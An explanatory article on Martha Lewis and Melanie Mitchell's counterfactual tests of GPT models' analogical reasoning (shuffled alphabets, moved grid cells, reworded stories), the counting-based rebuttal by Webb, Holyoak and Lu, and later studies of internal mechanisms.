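# Martha Lewis on whether language models reason like humans, and how to test it

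## Why does Martha Lewis test language models on altered puzzles?

Martha Lewis, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, studies how people and AI systems form and combine abstract concepts. She argues that a good score on a familiar reasoning test does not show that a large language model, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, reasons abstractly. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that text may include puzzles similar to those in the test. Lewis therefore argues that both models and people should also take altered versions, which require the same reasoning but are unlikely to resemble the training text. When she ran such tests with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, the GPT models did worse on most of the altered puzzles, while people mostly kept up their scores.

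Lewis came to the question from the study of concepts. According to the University of Oxford's *Martha Lewis* page, she studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford and completed a doctorate at Bristol in 2015 with a thesis on how vague concepts combine. She later taught at Bristol. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Study* (2025), she went to the institute as a research fellow to work with Mitchell, and their collaboration led to the experiments. She is now assistant professor of neurosymbolic AI at Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbolic structure such as the rules of logic.

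Lewis told the University of Amsterdam's *Integrating human logic to enhance AI models* (2026) that language models owe their success to the amount of data behind them, and so "they perform worse on new data that they have not seen before". The outline of her current fellowship project, in the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study's *Martha Lewis*, suggests a cause. People can manipulate symbols, whereas language models seem to rely largely on shallow pattern matching, which means answering from similarity to material seen in training. Testing whether a model does this requires a task on which pattern matching and abstract reasoning lead to different answers. Lewis and Mitchell found one in a kind of puzzle that is more than forty years old.

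### Analogies made of letters

Analogical reasoning means seeing that two situations share a structure of relations, and using one to draw a conclusion about the other. Cup is to coffee as bowl is to soup because a cup holds coffee and a bowl holds soup. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), Mitchell gave the everyday example of hearing someone's story and replying that the same thing happened to you, when you have actually mapped their situation onto a similar one of your own. Psychologists value analogy tests because they are good measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

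Real analogies are hard to study because they draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world. In *The Copycat Project*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1984) therefore looked for the smallest domain that would still show the essentials of analogy, and chose the alphabet. He compared it to the ideal gas of physics, which doesn't exist but isolates the properties that matter. In a typical puzzle, a b c changes to a b d, and the solver has to work out what happened and do "the same thing" to p q r. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) describes each string as a miniature situation containing objects (letters or groups of letters) and relations among them, with the change from the first string to the second as an event.

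These letter-string analogies have no single correct answer. Most of the people Hofstadter asked quickly and confidently said p q s, having inferred that the last letter should be replaced by its successor. A few said p q d, on the rule that the last letter becomes "d". Even fewer left p q r unchanged because it has no "c" to replace. For the target p q r s, he listed about ten answers, including replacing the whole string with a b d. All of them fit the example, yet people agree on which is best. Hofstadter attributed this agreement to habits of perception and grouping that people can't suppress, even when nothing is at stake.

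He also showed that this agreement easily breaks down. With r q p as the target, one could alter either the rightmost letter or the one that comes latest in the alphabet. With x y z, the favoured rule can't be applied because "z" has no successor. Later tests of language models mostly avoid such cases, but they have the same scoring problem. The "accuracy" that researchers report on letter strings is the share of a solver's answers that match the rule most people prefer.

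### The claim about GPT-3

In December 2022 three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) gave puzzles of this sort to GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's leading models. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) used four kinds of task to test whether the model could solve analogies zero-shot, meaning without training on the task or solved examples in the prompt. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in July 2023.

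| Task | What the solver does | People who took it | How GPT-3 compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Fills the empty cell of a 3 × 3 grid of numbers that follows hidden rules | 40 UCLA students | Above the student average on every problem type |
| Letter strings | Applies a change seen in one string to another | 57 UCLA students | Above the student average overall |
| Verbal analogies | Completes "A is to B as C is to ..." | 57 online participants, plus existing data for three other problem sets | As good or better on three sets, slightly lower on the fourth |
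| Stories | Picks which of two stories shares the causal structure of a third | 54 UCLA students | Clearly below the students |

For the letter strings, Webb and colleagues wrote new problems around six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first letter with its predecessor, deleting a repeated letter, correcting one wrong letter in a sequence, and sorting. Some problems also contained up to three generalizations, or added differences between the example and the target. For instance, the target might run backwards (l k j i) or have doubled letters (i i j j k k l l). GPT-3's odds of giving the expected answer were 1.76 times those of the students. Each further generalization cut the model's odds roughly in half and the students' odds by about a third. Largely the same problem subtypes were hard for both, with a correlation of 0.7.

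Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "appears to display an emergent ability to reason by analogy". Emergent here means that the ability arose from general training on text, without anyone training the model for it. They acknowledged that the model had no long-term memory for episodes, little physical understanding, and trouble with causal relations between unlike stories, but still called the capacity "very general". They also raised the possibility that the sheer diversity of the training data had forced GPT-3 to develop mechanisms like those behind human analogy.

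How much this shows depends on whether the problems were new to the model. The digit matrices were newly designed, so GPT-3 could not have seen any. Letter-string problems date from the 1980s, and Webb and colleagues conceded during peer review that the model might have trained on some, because a number of web pages discuss them. Writing new puzzles of an old type only partly solves this, because a model trained on many examples that use the ordinary alphabet may complete another one by resemblance, without having a general concept of "successor".

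### Keeping the reasoning and changing the rules

A way to attack this problem came from a different line of work in July 2023. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models in general apply transferable skills or rely on procedures that fit only the usual form of a task. Earlier studies had mostly tested models on new instances of a known task, but Wu and colleagues changed the task's assumptions.

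Their simplest case is two-digit addition. In base 10, 35 + 26 = 61. Base 9 uses the same procedure, adding the columns from the right and carrying, but a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. So 5 + 6 leaves 2 and carries 1, and 35 + 26 = 62. They treated a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a set of background conditions *w*, which they called a world. Most text about a task assumes one default world. The tester keeps *f*, replaces *w* with a counterfactual world, states the new conditions in the prompt and compares the model's accuracy in the two worlds. A gap counts as evidence that the model has overfitted to the default world, provided the altered version is inherently about as hard as the original.

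A model might also fail because it missed the new conditions and kept adding in base 10. So Wu and colleagues paired each task with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer changes under the new conditions. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one.

Wu and colleagues built eleven tasks of this kind. Models had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a guitar with altered tuning, and run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. The researchers took this to mean that the models had some abstract skill but also relied on procedures that did not transfer.

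The following month, Damian Hodel and Jevin West of the University of Washington applied a similar idea to letter strings. In *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023), they shuffled the whole alphabet, so that it began x y l k w b f, and gave the new order in the prompt. They also widened the step between letters from one place to two, so that a b c d changed to a b c f. With both alterations, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It did better on deleting a repeated letter and on sorting, where the solver only handles letters already in the string and doesn't have to supply a new one from the alphabet.

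Webb had expected the new puzzles to be much harder for people as well. Hodel and West tested this with 121 undergraduates, whose accuracy stayed high throughout, and added the results in a May 2024 version of their paper. They concluded only that the altered puzzles were fair, and drew nothing further from the gap between the students and GPT-3. Adults would presumably outscore children on such puzzles too, they pointed out, and nobody would infer that children cannot reason about new problems. Their comprehension check was rather lenient, however. It required GPT-3 to keep at least 30% of its original accuracy on puzzles with only slight changes, and GPT-3 fell below that on one of the six kinds.

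### One puzzle and the inference behind it

Lewis and Mitchell took up the method in early 2024. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, moved the letters by degrees, from a single swap to a nearly complete reshuffle, and also replaced the alphabet with ordered lists of symbols. One of their sample prompts shows an alphabet in which "b" and "u" have changed places:

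a u c d e f g ... (the usual order up to p) ... q r s t b v w x y z

Suppose that in this alphabet i j k l changes to i j k m. What does q r s t change to?

Only the last letter of the example has changed, from "l" to "m", which comes right after "l" in the list. The natural rule is to replace the last letter with its successor. In q r s t, the last letter is "t", which is followed by "b" in the list, so the answer is q r s b. A solver who relies on the usual alphabet will say q r s u. That solver may have found the right rule and only looked up the successor in the wrong alphabet. The example doesn't reveal this mistake, because "m" follows "l" in both alphabets.

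Some strings don't distinguish the two solvers. If the string to be changed were e f g h, both solvers would answer e f g i, because the swap doesn't affect those letters. This is one reason to vary how many letters move, since a solver that relies on the usual alphabet is less likely to be right by luck when more letters are out of place. The comprehension check for letter strings is to ask which letter now follows "t". A model that answers "b" but then completes the puzzle with "u" has evidently understood the new order but failed to use it.

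The inference that Lewis and Mitchell draw from such puzzles rests on a few premises. One is that abstract reasoning should survive the change. "Replace the last letter with the next one" does not specify any particular letter, so a solver who has grasped the rule and can read the list should do about as well with the altered alphabet as with the ordinary one. They call this robustness. Another is that reliance on similarity to training data should not survive. A model has presumably met r s t u countless times and r s t b hardly ever, and if it answers by resemblance then its accuracy should drop substantially. (Wu and colleagues had not promised that their variants were absent from the training text, only that they departed from the usual conditions. Lewis and Mitchell need the stronger assumption that their puzzles are unlikely to resemble anything there.)

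The argument also depends on how people do on the altered puzzles. An unfamiliar alphabet might make the puzzle harder for anyone, since the solver has to consult a list instead of reciting from memory. If people's scores fell as much as a model's, the model's drop wouldn't indicate a weakness specific to machines. But if people do just as well on the altered puzzles, added difficulty is a less likely explanation for the drop. In their longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) hold people and models to the same standard. They expect any robust reasoner, "LLM (or human solver)", to perform comparably on the originals and the variants.

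Lewis also has a practical reason for testing models on altered puzzles. People use these models in situations that no test designer foresaw, and "the world is so much richer than even their training data", as she told the Santa Fe Institute. Webb, Holyoak and Lu dispute her inference. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they replied that the models fail on shuffled alphabets because they are bad at counting, and that they can still reason by analogy.

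## What happened when people and GPT models took the altered tests?

Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. They used simple zero-shot prompts, and the models had to answer without first working through the problem in writing. They were checking a claim that Webb and colleagues had made about this setting. The first results, on simple letter strings, appeared at a conference in 2024. A longer study added harder letter strings, grids of digits and short stories. Its preprint had "Large Language Models" in the title, but the title of the journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), names only the family of models tested.

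Some alterations showed a much clearer difference between the models and people than others did. Unfamiliar alphabets lowered the models' scores on the simplest letter strings, and moving the empty cell lowered them on the digit grids, while people did about as well as before. GPT-4 also did worse on the stories when the right answer came second, but the order made no difference to people. Replacing digits with symbols hardly affected the models or people, and rewording the stories lowered the scores of both GPT-4 and people. People did so badly on the harder letter strings that comparing them with the models is much less informative there.

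### The simplest letter strings

Lewis and Mitchell made permuted alphabets by picking 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters at random and reordering them. They made seven alphabets at each level. For each of Webb and colleagues' six kinds of change, they wrote ten puzzles per alphabet, which gave 420 puzzles per level, and they wrote another 420 with the ordinary alphabet. They also made two alphabets of ten symbols each and wrote 40 puzzles with them, in which the solver only has to find a successor or a predecessor.

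Across the easy and the harder letter strings, 263 people took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. All were native English speakers, and each solved 14 puzzles after seeing one worked example. The models saw the alphabet and the puzzle but no worked example. Lewis and Mitchell also tried a prompt close to the human instructions, including the worked example, but all three models did worse with it, so leaving the example out did not put them at a disadvantage. The reported scores come from the best of three prompts, which Hodel and West had used before.

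On puzzles with zero generalizations, people gave the expected answer 75.4% of the time, averaged over all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 45.2% for GPT-4 and 35.0% for GPT-3.5. These averages don't show whether a solver is robust, which depends on how its accuracy changes from one alphabet to the next. In Lewis and Mitchell's graph of the results, people's accuracy stays roughly level from the ordinary alphabet through to the symbols, while the models' accuracy drops on the permuted alphabets and drops sharply again on the symbols.

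The size of the drop is harder to determine, because the graph doesn't give a figure for each alphabet. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026), which Mitchell co-wrote, reports that the GPT models scored about 60% on the ordinary alphabet. That is well above their averages across all the puzzles, nearly four fifths of which used permuted alphabets. The symbol result is less precise, since it rests on only 40 puzzles per model and covers two of the six kinds of change. The different mix of puzzles could account for some of the fall, but people faced the same mix without a comparable drop.

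People did clearly better than the GPT models on every kind of change except extending a sequence, though GPT-3 also did about as well as people at deleting a repeated letter. That was one of GPT-3's better tasks in Hodel and West's study too.

The longer journal paper evidently reuses the conference paper's answers for its simplest puzzles, so it doesn't independently confirm this result. The conference paper accepted 134 participants, who solved 14 puzzles each, for a total of 1,876 answers, and the journal paper gives the same total for those puzzles. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) provides some outside support. It used Lewis and Mitchell's prompts with Llama-3.1 70B, a Meta model, whose accuracy also fell as the alphabet moved further from the usual order, even though each prompt contained a solved example.

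People beat all three GPT models even on the original puzzles, which use the ordinary alphabet. Webb and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 beat their UCLA students on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored about the same in both studies, and the results differed mainly because Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on the simplest puzzles than the UCLA students had. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the procedure or the pool of participants might explain the higher human scores.

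GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were no better than GPT-3 at these puzzles. OpenAI had trained the two newer models further to hold conversations, and Lewis and Mitchell suggest that this may have weakened the models' ability to continue a pattern, though they did not test the idea.

### Did the models understand the new alphabets?

The comprehension checks asked for a letter's neighbour on either side in the new alphabet. When both letters were in their usual places, the models almost never went wrong. The more informative cases are those in which at least one of the two letters had moved:

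| Model | Names the next letter | Names the previous letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% |

GPT-3 has no second figure because it was no longer available by then. GPT-3.5 did worst at naming the previous letter in alphabets with only two letters moved, getting it right about half the time. Every model tested scored at least 94% on both questions with the symbol alphabets.

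Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models generally understood the new alphabets. The evidence is strongest for GPT-4, which almost always found a letter's neighbour but gave the expected answer to fewer than half the puzzles. The other two models named the wrong neighbour a fifth or a quarter of the time, so they would miss some puzzles even after finding the rule. Misreading the alphabet may therefore account for part of their drop in accuracy.

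### Harder letter strings

The longer study also used puzzles with one, two or three generalizations. In a puzzle with one, a b c might change to a b c d, and the solver has to do the same to the longer string i j k l m n. In one with three, a b c changes to a b d and the target is l l x k k x j j x i i x, which has doubled letters, runs backwards and has an "x" after each pair. This table gives the share of expected answers over all the alphabets used:

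| Solver | No generalizations | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

A single generalization cut people's accuracy by more than half and left GPT-3 only 2.5 points behind. That comparison flatters GPT-3, which was no longer available for the symbol puzzles at this level. People did take them, and did badly. These puzzles supplied more than a quarter of the human answers, so people's lead over GPT-3 on the letter alphabets alone must have been larger. (Nobody took symbol puzzles with two or three generalizations, which Lewis and Mitchell expected to be at least as hard.)

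Lewis and Mitchell hold people to the same standard of robustness as the models. People met it on the simplest puzzles, but on puzzles with one generalization, their accuracy fell substantially when symbols replaced letters. A model's drop on those puzzles therefore can't count as a weakness specific to machines.

On puzzles with one or two generalizations, the models still lost more accuracy than people did when the alphabet was permuted, but the difference was smaller than on puzzles with none. With three generalizations, people and models both scored poorly on every alphabet, and their accuracy stayed roughly constant. That steadiness isn't evidence of robust reasoning, because a solver who seldom gets the ordinary version right has little accuracy to lose. The finding that people cope with new alphabets and the models don't therefore rests mostly on the puzzles with no generalizations.

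Part of people's low scores may come from the scoring, which accepts only one answer even for backwards strings like Hofstadter's r q p.

### What the mistakes looked like

Lewis and Mitchell also examined the answers that differed from the expected ones. They hand-sorted 184 human errors and about 160 errors each from GPT-3 and GPT-4, all on the simplest puzzles.

| Kind of error | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
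|---|---|---|---|
| Follows another rule that fits the example | 38.6% | 22.0% | 5.8% |
| Applies a rule that doesn't fit the example | 14.7% | 32.7% | 31.0% |
| Resembles the target, but follows no clear rule | 34.2% | 42.7% | 55.5% |
| Has nothing to do with the target | 12.5% | 2.7% | 7.7% |

Many of the "errors" in the first row come from taking the example literally. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles, f g h i changes to f g h j, and the solver has to change e f g h in the same way. The expected answer is e f g i, with the last letter replaced by its successor. Some people wrote e f g j, using the rule "replace the last letter with j", which also fits the example.

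GPT-4 gave literal answers of this kind too, but people also found more inventive rules. When b f g h i changes to e f g h i, the expected rule is to repair the broken sequence. Some people instead saw that the first letter had moved three places along the alphabet, from b to e, so they moved a letter in the target by the same amount, which neither model did.

Strict scoring does not seem to create the gap between people and the models. People's errors were more often defensible, and if the samples were representative, accepting every rule that fits the example would raise people's accuracy from about 75% to 85%, GPT-4's from 45% to 57% and GPT-3's from 49% to 52%. This is a rough estimate, because Lewis and Mitchell sampled the models' errors evenly across puzzle types and alphabets.

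The errors give less direct support to the idea that the models were falling back on familiar text. Using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt would be clear evidence of this, and both models made that mistake, while very few people did. But Lewis and Mitchell list it with several other errors, such as adding two letters instead of one, reversing the target or repeating it, and don't report how often each occurred. For both models, the largest group of errors follows no rule that the researchers could identify.

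### Grids of digits

The second test used Webb and colleagues' digit matrices, such as this one:

```
2  3  4
3  4  5
4  5  [ ]
```

Here the numbers rise by one along each row and down each column, so 6 belongs in the empty cell. Other grids repeat one digit along a row or column, rearrange the same three digits in every row, or combine the contents of two cells to make a third. Harder problems use several rules together.

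Lewis and Mitchell altered the grids in two ways. In one version, the empty cell could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits. They recruited 301 people, who each solved ten problems from a single version. GPT-3 was no longer available, so they could test only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two later versions of GPT-4 did no better than the one reported here.

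| Solver | Original grids | Empty cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people on the original grids by almost ten points. Moving the empty cell lowered each model's accuracy by 33 points, while people's rose by nearly six, leaving the models far behind. The drop appeared at every level of difficulty. This is the clearest result in the two papers because the models started ahead. On the letter strings, they started behind people, so one could say that they were simply weaker at the task.

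GPT-4 probably hadn't misread the grid. In a comprehension check, it correctly located the missing element of a simple grid in all nine positions. GPT-3.5 did so in six, so confusion about the layout may partly explain its drop.

The original layout may also have helped these models for a reason that has little to do with analogy. Filling in an empty cell at the end amounts to continuing the text, which is what language models learn to do, whereas the answer for a cell in the middle belongs earlier in the prompt. Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation. If it is right, the 81% on the original grids depended partly on the position of the empty cell.

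The symbol grids should be unfamiliar too, yet GPT-4 lost less than two points on them and people about one, so unfamiliar content alone did not make the models fail. The only exceptions by problem type were small. People did worse on symbol grids with three rules, and the models did slightly worse on those that combine cells. However, this variant was easier in one respect. Symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell left out the grids in which numbers rise or fall. Solvers had to track which symbols were the same and which were different, but never had to work out which comes next. In the letter strings, symbols lowered scores most on puzzles that asked for a successor or predecessor.

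### Stories with the same causes

For the third test, Lewis and Mitchell used 18 story problems that the psychologist Dedre Gentner and colleagues had published in 1993. In one of them, a mule called Julius sees some pears on a window sill. He suspects they are rotten and wants to get some to check, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver then reads two stories about a girl called Cindy, who sees some records she can't afford. In one, she thinks the records look bad and wants to buy them to check. In the other, she really wants them, and decides they are probably boring only after finding that they cost too much. The first is the better analogy because its events have the same causes as those in Julius's story, even though both Cindy stories contain much the same things. Solvers could also answer that the two were equally good.

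The study had 245 participants, who worked on six problems each and earned an extra dollar for every right answer. GPT-4 did all 18 problems twice, getting 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 right when it came second. People scored 78% either way.

The effect of order on GPT-4 is based on five stories, all of which it got right in the same order and wrong in the other. If order made no difference, and each such mismatch were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about once in 16 times. That is suggestive but not strong evidence. Webb and colleagues' data add some weight, because GPT-4 had scored 16 out of 18 with the correct story first and 11 with it second, though on the same 18 problems. Even with the order effect, GPT-4 did better than people overall. It was right 86% of the time across both orders, eight percentage points more often than they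 were.

Lewis and Mitchell had noticed that in these problems the correct story often matched the original sentence by sentence, while the wrong one did not, so a solver could pick the right answer from the wording alone. They rewrote each correct story to remove the resemblance. For example, they shortened the story of Cindy's hunch to three sentences that told the same events in a different way.

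On the reworded stories, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, still slightly above people's, which fell from 78% to 70%. The similar wording had apparently helped both. GPT-4's drop was larger, but it amounts to five answers out of 36, and Lewis and Mitchell say that 18 stories are too few to establish whether GPT-4 is really more sensitive to wording.

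## Does failing an altered test show that a model cannot reason by analogy?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu agree that GPT models do badly on shuffled alphabets, but they explain it differently. Their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, appeared as a preprint in April 2024 and, with further experiments, in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in May 2025. They argue that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count along a list, which language models do poorly. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, a skill that a test requires but is not meant to measure. Someone who is good at arithmetic but can't read will fail a written arithmetic test, and GPT-4 might fail these puzzles for a similar reason.

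### Letting GPT-4 run code

To test this, Webb, Holyoak and Lu used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. The puzzles used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet:

| Positions | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | x y l k w b f z t n j r q |
| 14 to 26 | a h v g m u o p d i c s e |

Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n. What does p d i c change to? The model typically wrote code to look up each letter's position, which turns the puzzle into one about numbers:

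| | Letters | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Example, before | b f z t | 6 7 8 9 |
| Example, after | b f z n | 6 7 8 10 |
| String to change | p d i c | 21 22 23 24 |
| Answer | p d i s | 21 22 23 25 |

The last number in the example goes up by one, so 24 becomes 25, and the 25th letter is "s".

Without code, GPT-4 gave the expected answer to 21.7% of the puzzles. With code, it did about as well as people, with no significant difference between them (P = 0.92). Nobody had told it to use code or mentioned that positions mattered. When the researchers told the same version not to run code, its accuracy was 22.5%, so the gain came from the code. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step in writing also helped, but it still did much worse than people and the code-running version. When the researchers asked it how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, using distances of up to two places in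 either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

Some of the best evidence for the counting explanation is in the supplement to the 2024 preprint. In ten of the puzzles, the solver had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. GPT-4 got nine wrong, each time taking the gap to be one place instead of two without using code to measure it. In the tenth it ran the code and gave the right answer. GPT-4 may have seen Hodel and West's puzzles, which were public before its training data ended, so the preprint also includes a test on a newly shuffled alphabet. The code-running version did about as well on it as before.

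Webb, Holyoak and Lu also found GPT-4's mistakes humanlike. With code, 38% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the errors made by Lewis and Mitchell's participants. For example, a puzzle might change x k l y w to x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the new alphabet. Applying that rule to h r q a j gives the expected answer, j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. The participants had solved different puzzles with different alphabets, so the similar percentages are weaker evidence of humanlike mistakes than they look. In the preprint, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, and all but one of those 23 errors came from sorting or correcting a sequence.

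### Does the puzzle need counting?

Lewis and Mitchell answered the preprint in November 2024, before the step-by-step, no-code and distance tests had appeared. They deny that solvers have to convert letters into positions. A solver needs to know only what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet shown, not that "b" is sixth and "p" is twenty-first. They changed the alphabet to test that general understanding. They add that arithmetic defeats the purpose of the letter-string domain, since Hofstadter and Mitchell designed it so that arithmetical facts about letters would play no role.

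They also point out that code helped less with sorting and with correcting a sequence, and that Webb, Holyoak and Lu had not tried using code on symbol alphabets. According to the error counts in the preprint, GPT-4 with code got only 6 of 40 puzzles right on sorting and correcting, compared with 64 of 80 on the other four kinds of change. This doesn't necessarily set it apart from people, since Webb, Holyoak and Lu report that its pattern across the six kinds matched the human one reasonably well, except on the puzzles that skipped a letter.

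The 2025 version adds the argument that GPT-4 used the code to turn a strange problem into a familiar one, as people also do. Psychologists call this re-representation. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) describes it as changing how one represents one or both situations so that they match better. For instance, someone comparing the solar system to an atom may group the eight planets together instead of matching each one to an electron.

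The comparison is partly fair, because GPT-4 chose the recoding by itself and the recoding did make the two changes look alike. But it also removed the unfamiliarity that Lewis and Mitchell had deliberately introduced. Once the puzzle reads 6 7 8 9, it is familiar again to a solver that depends on resemblance to its training data. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with a programming tool can solve these puzzles, which is a real ability, but it does not settle how GPT-4 alone handles a relation it has to pick up from an unfamiliar list.

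GPT-4 passed nearly all of Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks, yet it could rarely say how far apart two letters were. These results are compatible because the tasks require different abilities. In a comprehension check, the model is given one letter and names its neighbour, which it can do by finding that letter in the prompt and copying the one beside it. In the distance test, it is given two letters and has to work out how they are related. The puzzle above requires both abilities, because the solver has to recognise that "n" comes right after "t" and then find what comes right after "c". The comprehension checks test only the second step, so passing them doesn't show that GPT-4 could recognise the relation in the example, which is a gap in Lewis and Mitchell's case.

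Recognising that relation may not always require counting. When the letters are next to each other, the solver only has to notice that they are. Noticing such relations is a large part of analogy in this domain, so a model that can't do it has trouble with more than arithmetic. When the change skips a letter, "counting" is a better description. The 10.8% figure combines all the distances, so we can't tell from it how often GPT-4 recognised immediate neighbours. Webb, Holyoak and Lu also used an alphabet in which every letter had moved, while Lewis and Mitchell's checks covered alphabets with between two and twenty letters moved.

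Other results fit the counting explanation poorly. The symbol alphabets for the simplest puzzles had only ten items, so there was less to count, yet they lowered the models' scores the most, though on just 40 puzzles. The digit grids have no list to count along. A solver might have to count rows and columns to find the empty cell, but GPT-4 could find that cell and still did much worse when its position changed. Choosing between two stories requires no counting, so counting can't explain why GPT-4 did better when the correct story came first. The *PNAS Nexus* reply discusses only the letter strings.

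The broader objection about auxiliary demands still applies, because the position of an empty cell or of the right story could lower a model's score without affecting its ability to reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu stress that skills that occur together in people may not occur together in a machine. That weakens the human comparison on which Lewis and Mitchell rely. People's steady scores show that the altered puzzles are no harder for people, but the puzzles could still be harder for a model for reasons unrelated to analogy.

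### When success and failure mislead

Lewis has since co-authored a survey of how researchers test whether neural networks can recombine what they know, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025). It helps explain how little a test score alone can establish. Anyone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus". This consistent handling of new combinations is called systematicity. It can be behavioural, meaning it appears in a system's answers, or representational, meaning the system's internal representations have reusable parts that combine in regular ways. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn famously argued that human thought needs the representational kind. Most tests of AI systems measure only the behavioural kind.

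Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases, depending on what the system does and whether the test really demands the skill:

| Does the test demand the skill? | Result | What it says about the system's representations |
|---|---|---|
| No, or nobody has shown that it does | Success or failure | Nothing |
| Yes | Success | They are probably systematic, but only a look inside could confirm it |
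| Yes | Failure | The system lacks systematic representations, or has them and can't use them |

A subject can pass a reasoning test by using a shortcut. Psychologists have long tested whether animals understand "same" and "different" by showing them a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and having them pick another pair that matches in the same way. Some animals responded only to how varied a set of items was, without comparing relations.

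A child or a model can also fail a test despite having the ability it measures. A child may know that a hidden toy still exists but not look for it because something else is more interesting. Vegner and colleagues give a similar example from language research: COGS, a test in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. A revised version removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that didn't affect their meaning. The same models then did much better on unfamiliar sentence structures, so their earlier failures were evidently due in part to how the formulas were written.

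GPT-3's success with the ordinary alphabet belongs in the table's top row, because resemblance to training data could have produced it. Lewis and Mitchell's altered puzzles were meant to require the skill itself. Even if they do, the models' failure leaves both explanations in the bottom row open. The drop is good evidence that accuracy depended on the familiar form of the task. Showing that the models have no abstract idea of "successor" would take evidence about how they reach their answers, which Lewis and Mitchell say their study doesn't provide. They allow that language models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning, but deny that it is general and robust.

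### Evidence from inside the models

Webb, Holyoak and Lu also called for research on internal mechanisms, and several studies have now looked for them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), Webb and others studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. The model was given two short sequences that followed a rule, such as "cup lamp cup" and "tree road tree", and had to complete a third, "fish door". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "fish". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "door". The words were arbitrary, so associations between them did not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

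Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Heads in the early layers mark each word as an A or a B according to which words match. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next, and later heads retrieve the word that fills that role. To check this, they built pairs of prompts in which the same word played different roles, and copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt to the other. The model's answers shifted as predicted. Disabling the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling other heads did so only when almost none were left.

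This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only match patterns. But the task is simple, and the answer is always a word already in the prompt. The heads' output also contained some information about the particular words, so the As and Bs were not perfectly abstract.

Research on the same mechanism gives a direct example of a failure that hides an ability. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, examined three smaller models, including Google's Gemma 2-2B. Gemma completed only 17% of the sequences correctly after one example of the ABA rule, but 99% after ten. The three groups of heads were already working after one example, but their signal was weak. When Wessel copied in their activity from a ten-example prompt, accuracy on the one-example prompt rose to 88%. The copied activity carried a rule the model had already worked out from the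 longer prompt, so the experiment is better evidence that Gemma can apply the rule than that it can discover it. Even so, judging Gemma by its 17% score would miss most of what it could do. Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string problems also give only one example of the change, and Wessel found that more examples strengthened the signal in the same way on simple letter strings with the ordinary alphabet.

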